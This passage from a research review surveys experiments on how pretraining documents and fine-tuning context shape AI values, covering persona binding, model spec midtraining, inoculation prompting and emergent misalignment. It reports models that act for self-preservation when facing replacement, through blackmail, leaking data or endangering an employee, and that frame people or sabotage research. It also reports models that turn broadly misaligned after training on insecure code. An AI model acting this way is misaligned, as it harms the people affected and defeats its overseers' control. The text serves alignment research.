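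These benefits shrank when post-training did not match the persona. When Minder and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the persona's responses with the original ones from public datasets, early reflections lost their special advantage on the dilemmas. They call the missing step persona binding, meaning that post-training has to connect the assistant to the character from pre-training. In the mixture formula, the reflections give one persona its values, but responses in another voice can shift the weight to a different persona.

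They also showed that some of what the model learned from the reflections persists after fine-tuning. They removed from the fine-tuning data every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts to which that article applied. The model with early reflections still cited the missing article, on average at 21 per cent of its usual rate, while the baseline never did. Fine-tuning could not have taught the model about that article, so the citations must have come from pre-training.

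Minder and colleagues tested one fairly small round of supervised fine-tuning, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. Their conclusion that post-training cannot install values a model did not learn in pre-training is too strong for that experiment. They list the effect of reinforcement learning on persona binding as an open question.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

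| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini | 1.7 and 3 billion parameters |
| Added text | Documents about AIs | The same documents | First-person reflections |
| Timing | Throughout or late | Late | Throughout or late |
| Amount | About 5.5 billion tokens throughout, 0.5 billion late | 0.34 billion tokens | About 2.7 billion tokens |
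| Post-training | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | SFT and RL, without safety data | SFT in the persona's voice |
| Main tests | Two-option questions | Questions, chats and agent tasks | Multiple-choice questions and dilemmas |
| Lasting effect | Large | Only near the documents | Large if early and matched |

Some of the disagreement disappears when the tests are the same. OpenAI found an effect in the expected direction on the questions that Tice and colleagues used, but none in chats and agent tasks, which Tice and colleagues did not test. The models Tice and colleagues used were too weak for realistic agent tasks. Documents about AI may mostly affect situations like the ones they describe. OpenAI's models also chose the aligned action more often to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

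Timing only partly explains the results. Late text failed in OpenAI's chats and on the dilemmas in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, but late positive documents worked well for Tice and colleagues. Their rate after post-training was 9 per cent whether the documents ran throughout the corpus or came only at the very end. Late text might be enough to teach a model how to behave in familiar situations, while values that carry over to new ones might take longer to teach. The form of the text may matter too. Minder and colleagues found that third-person reflections did little to help small models follow the constitution.

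The amount of text is harder to judge. OpenAI's 340 million tokens are not far below the 500 million that Tice and colleagues added at the end, but they may have been a much smaller share of the total. Tice and colleagues' tokens were about 0.09 per cent of their corpus. If OpenAI's model had trained on 10 trillion tokens, an invented figure, its 340 million would have been about 0.003 per cent. In the refusal experiments by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, a fixed amount of safety text gave almost no protection when it followed trillions of other tokens.

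Post-training is a strong candidate because there is more direct evidence for its effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used a method related to model spec midtraining to train models on documents about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading voyages. They then trained the models on cases where the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. In tests where the two conflicted, a Gemma 4 model trained on the charter documents followed the charter more often than a control model. The difference was 34 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, but 8 per cent after reinforcement learning without reasoning. When the model reasoned before answering, reinforcement learning weakened the effect only slightly.

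A small amount of contrary fine-tuning data can also undo much of the effect of training on many documents. A larger model in the same study, trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents, followed the charter in 90 per cent of conflicts. When Baines and colleagues changed 2 per cent of its 8,192 fine-tuning examples to favour the cheaper crew, the rate fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

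OpenAI's mathematics and coding tasks probably contained nothing so directly opposed to the documents. Reinforcement learning may still have given the model habits that mattered more in chats and agent tasks, since scores on nearly all the chat tests improved as it continued. None of the three main experiments applied reinforcement learning to a model that had seen text about AI early in training. Doing that, and testing the model in chats, would help separate the effect of timing from the effect of post-training.

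### Traits from human characters

The Assistant Axis suggests that an assistant draws on human characters as well as fictional AIs. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this with short synthetic stories whose characters are all human. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper gives friendly-sounding but subtly harmful advice. The fine-tuned assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. An assistant trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of conversations with a rude user.

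The assistant also picked up attitudes that no character had voiced. In another set of stories, the helpers always gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language showed whether they enjoyed it. When asked to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, the assistant chose the spreadsheet 66 per cent of the time after stories whose helpers liked spreadsheets, 43 per cent after neutral stories, and 16 per cent after stories whose helpers disliked them.

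The researchers gave different characters different quirks to see which characters most influence the assistant. When someone said not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the quirks, in case one was easier to learn. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' quirk in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10 per cent. If a system prompt told the assistant to be dismissive, the dismissive characters' quirk became the more common one. The model had therefore learned both quirks and linked each to a type of character.

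The same method can reveal less obvious similarities. In one experiment, the researchers finished the stories before filling in the name of a university, for instance on a cup or a sweatshirt. The assistant adopted the quirk of characters from elite universities in 49.6 per cent of conversations, compared with 21.7 per cent for characters from other universities. The model seems to represent the assistant as more like someone from Yale than someone from Middle Tennessee State, although its developers presumably did not try to teach it that.

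These results only partly fit the persona selection model. The model seems to treat the assistant as one character among others, and similar characters share traits. But a third-person story about a helpful woman who mentions bees gives no evidence about who the assistant is, and the corpus probably contains no ready-made persona with that habit. The researchers think the model instead learns what follows a certain kind of situation, then applies what it learned wherever its internal state is similar enough. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not transfer significantly better than stories about people.

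The stories made up all of the fine-tuning data, whereas a real corpus would mix them with a lot of other text. When the researchers fine-tuned a base model on a mixture more like pre-training data, the transfer was much weaker. That may be one reason the kindly AI in *Huckleberry Finn* had so little effect. If human characters do influence an assistant at full scale, a filter that removes only stories about dangerous AI would miss other influential text, such as a novel about a polite and knowledgeable adviser who turns on a rude client.

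## The same fine-tuning examples, two different lessons

Suppose a chatbot's fine-tuning data contains many conversations in which it prefers cream cheese to Brie. These examples fit equally well with a preference for cheap, widely available things, a preference for American things, or a taste for mild cheese that doesn't extend to anything else. All three lead to the same answers to the questions in the data, and they differ only when someone asks the chatbot about other subjects, such as art or cars.

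By Bayes' theorem, even ten thousand examples don't change the odds between two rules if they fit both equally well. Fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian updating, but this suggests that what a model learned earlier could determine which rule it learns from the examples.

### Two reasons to like cream cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this with two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model. They wrote two versions of a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave. One version explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and the other explained them by attachment to America. They then trained each copy on synthetic documents about a different version. The released documents include a survey of Llama's food preferences and a review of a Californian Monterey Jack, written as if by Llama.

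Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same conversations about cheese. The copy with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other copy endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that had the documents and general instruction tuning, but no cheese conversations, generalised the values less well than copies that had both the documents and the cheese conversations.

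Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and measured what the two stages achieve together beyond their separate effects. For a trait such as pro-American opinions, they calculated

both stages − cheese only − documents only + neither.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives pro-American answers 30 per cent of the time with neither stage, 32 per cent with only the cheese conversations, 40 per cent with only the documents and 60 per cent with both. The documents then add 10 points without the cheese conversations (40 − 30) and 28 points with them (60 − 32), a difference of 18 points. A difference of zero would mean that the documents have the same effect with or without the cheese conversations.

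| Model | Affordability (points) | America (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 (not significant) | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 (marginal) |
| OLMo | −0.8 (not significant) | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 (not significant) | +2.0 (not significant) |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 (not significant) |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

Llama shows a large effect for America and none for affordability. In OLMo, the cheese conversations weakened the trait, since the model gave fewer pro-American answers after both stages than after the America documents alone. OLMo's result is positive only because the same conversations lowered the trait further in the copy trained without the documents.

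Baines and colleagues had to rebuild some of the data and scoring, and they trained each version once, compared with four times for Li and colleagues. The two stages seem to reinforce each other in some models, but not reliably. *Tell, don't show* (2023), an earlier test on a small Llama 2 chat model, also found that written descriptions had a small but systematic effect on what the model learned from demonstrations.

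### Examples that favour one rule

When the examples do favour one rule, a small number can outweigh the documents. In the trading-voyage experiments by Baines and colleagues, changing 2 per cent of the examples to favour the cheaper crew undid most of the effect of the charter documents. In the reverse case, a model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew in 92 per cent of conflicts, but in only 46 per cent after 2 per cent of the examples favoured the charter.

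Only 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, gave any evidence about which rule was right. Even so, if each of them were twice as likely under one rule as under the other, the first 30 would cancel prior odds of a billion to one against that rule.

Documents also help only partly with rules that the examples never demonstrate. The charter has seven clauses, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples covered five. The charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a Gemma model with 27 billion.

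### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

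The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations with no emails or tools. The table shows how often two already post-trained Qwen models took a harmful action.

| Further training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar rates for the combination, 3 and 11 per cent. On both models, training on the documents and then fine-tuning without written reasoning also did better than fine-tuning with reasoning but without the documents, so written reasoning was not essential to the benefit.

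The advantage depends on how much fine-tuning data there is. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With the documents, Qwen2.5 reached similar results with about a fortieth of the examples. For Qwen3, fine-tuning with written reasoning eventually caught up, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. Almost no failures remain at that point, so the test can't show whether the documents would still help.

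Conflicting examples weakened the effect here too, though less abruptly than in the trading experiments. Baines and colleagues replaced 2 per cent of the Qwen2.5 examples with responses that violated the spec. Harmful actions rose from 6 to 31 per cent with the documents, compared with 65 per cent without them. At 20 per cent conflicting examples, the model with the documents returned to the 67 per cent rate it had before any of this training.

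Explaining the reasons for a rule also affected how models applied it. Some models trained on a spec of bare rules reinterpreted those rules to justify harmful actions, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 per cent of cases. Adding detailed subrules reduced the rate to 12 per cent, while adding explanations of about the same length instead reduced it to 2 per cent.

### Reasons in Claude's training

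In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report similar experiments on Anthropic's models. They tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would resort to blackmail, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. They first tried fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of similar situations in which the assistant never took the unethical option, but misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

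The researchers then generated new responses with a system prompt that encouraged the model to think about its ethics, and removed that prompt before training. The assistant still declined the unethical option, but more often explained why. Training on the best version of these responses cut misbehaviour to about 3 per cent. The assistant took the right action in both datasets, so the action alone can't account for the difference.

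Another dataset looked much less like the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like situations. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, misbehaviour was 19 times as common.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misbehaviour mainly to gaps in safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training about AIs in dramatic stories. As evidence, they note that Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

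The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, unlike most of the effects in OpenAI's experiment with documents about AI. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness, which may have reinforced what the documents taught in a way that OpenAI's mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks did not. But the two companies also used different models and documents, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

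Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar two-stage method for Gemini 3 Flash. It credits the chat fine-tuning with making the traits hold up in new situations.

### Insecure code on request

The context of a fine-tuning example can change what a model learns from it as much as earlier documents can. The clearest case is the 2025 experiment in which training on insecure code produced broad misbehaviour, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the three datasets behind the experiment.

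| Dataset | User's request | Assistant's response | Broad misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | A coding task | Insecure code, without warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same coding tasks | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

Models trained on the insecure dataset praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The educational dataset contains the same responses, so the difference in the models' behavior must come from the requests.

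Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that the educational models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the insecure dataset. The requests therefore had little effect on whether the models learned to write insecure code, but they greatly changed what else the models learned from the examples.

Some of the broader lesson remained. Dubiński and colleagues asked educational versions of GPT-4.1 general questions worded like the training requests, for example with mentions of a class and legitimate purposes. On average, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none when the questions had their usual wording. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording, and educational versions of GPT-4o barely showed the effect.

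### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan and colleagues turned this observation into a training method called inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, they add a system prompt that asks for the trait they don't want the model to learn. They leave the prompt out when they use the model.

In one test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples had no special prompt, the model learned to do both, even on unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with normal letters.

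The proposed explanation is that a prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Each fine-tuning step raises the correct next token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the prompt raises a Spanish word's probability from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.01, so the example hardly changes how the model chooses a language. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so training still pushes the model towards using them.

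A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), supports this explanation. It reports that the more strongly a prompt brings out a trait before training, the better it usually works as an inoculation.

The method also works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code examples nearly eliminated the broad misbehaviour, though the model still wrote insecure code. A prompt that mentioned writing code, but not the flaws in it, had no such effect.

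Kutasov and colleagues applied the same principle in reverse. They placed a prompt about stopping at nothing to achieve one's goals before highly ethical responses. Such responses are more surprising after such a prompt, and training on them reduced misbehaviour further.

Inoculation can leave the trait easy to bring back. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model.

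### The model that receives the example

An inoculation prompt works only if the model already connects it with the trait. Tan and colleagues showed this by first training a small Qwen model to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers that all began with "You are Alice". The model still spoke Spanish as Bob, so German had not spread. When they skipped the first stage and fine-tuned on the same examples, the model spoke German as Bob too.

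O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, combined this idea with document training. They added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model and trained the model on documents saying that AIs may misbehave only in a special mode marked by that token. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice on 21 per cent of test questions, compared with 49 per cent for a model that had the same system prompts but not the documents.

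The new token worked no better than an ordinary inoculation prompt. It was also an incomplete barrier, since telling the model it was in "quarantine mode", without using the token, raised the rate to 51 per cent. The approach did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family.

What a model learns from fine-tuning examples also depends on which model wrote them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for false answers. When they then used the same prompt with general questions, 21.6 per cent of answers were misaligned if Qwen3 had written the training answers, compared with 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In tests on two other models, this misalignment increased as the model being trained assigned lower probability to the training answers.

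Pre-training can also affect how far a lesson spreads. In a synthetic setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) varied how often an alternative behaviour appeared in pre-training, then fine-tuned models to show it on one task. When that task was hard, the behaviour's spread to other areas, measured relative to the task itself, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the behaviour became more common in pre-training. Pre-training made little difference when the task was easy. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

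The effect of a fine-tuning example depends on the model being trained. Developers who reuse a dataset on a new base model need to test the result again, including on questions unlike those in the data, because two models that learned the same answers can respond differently to such questions.
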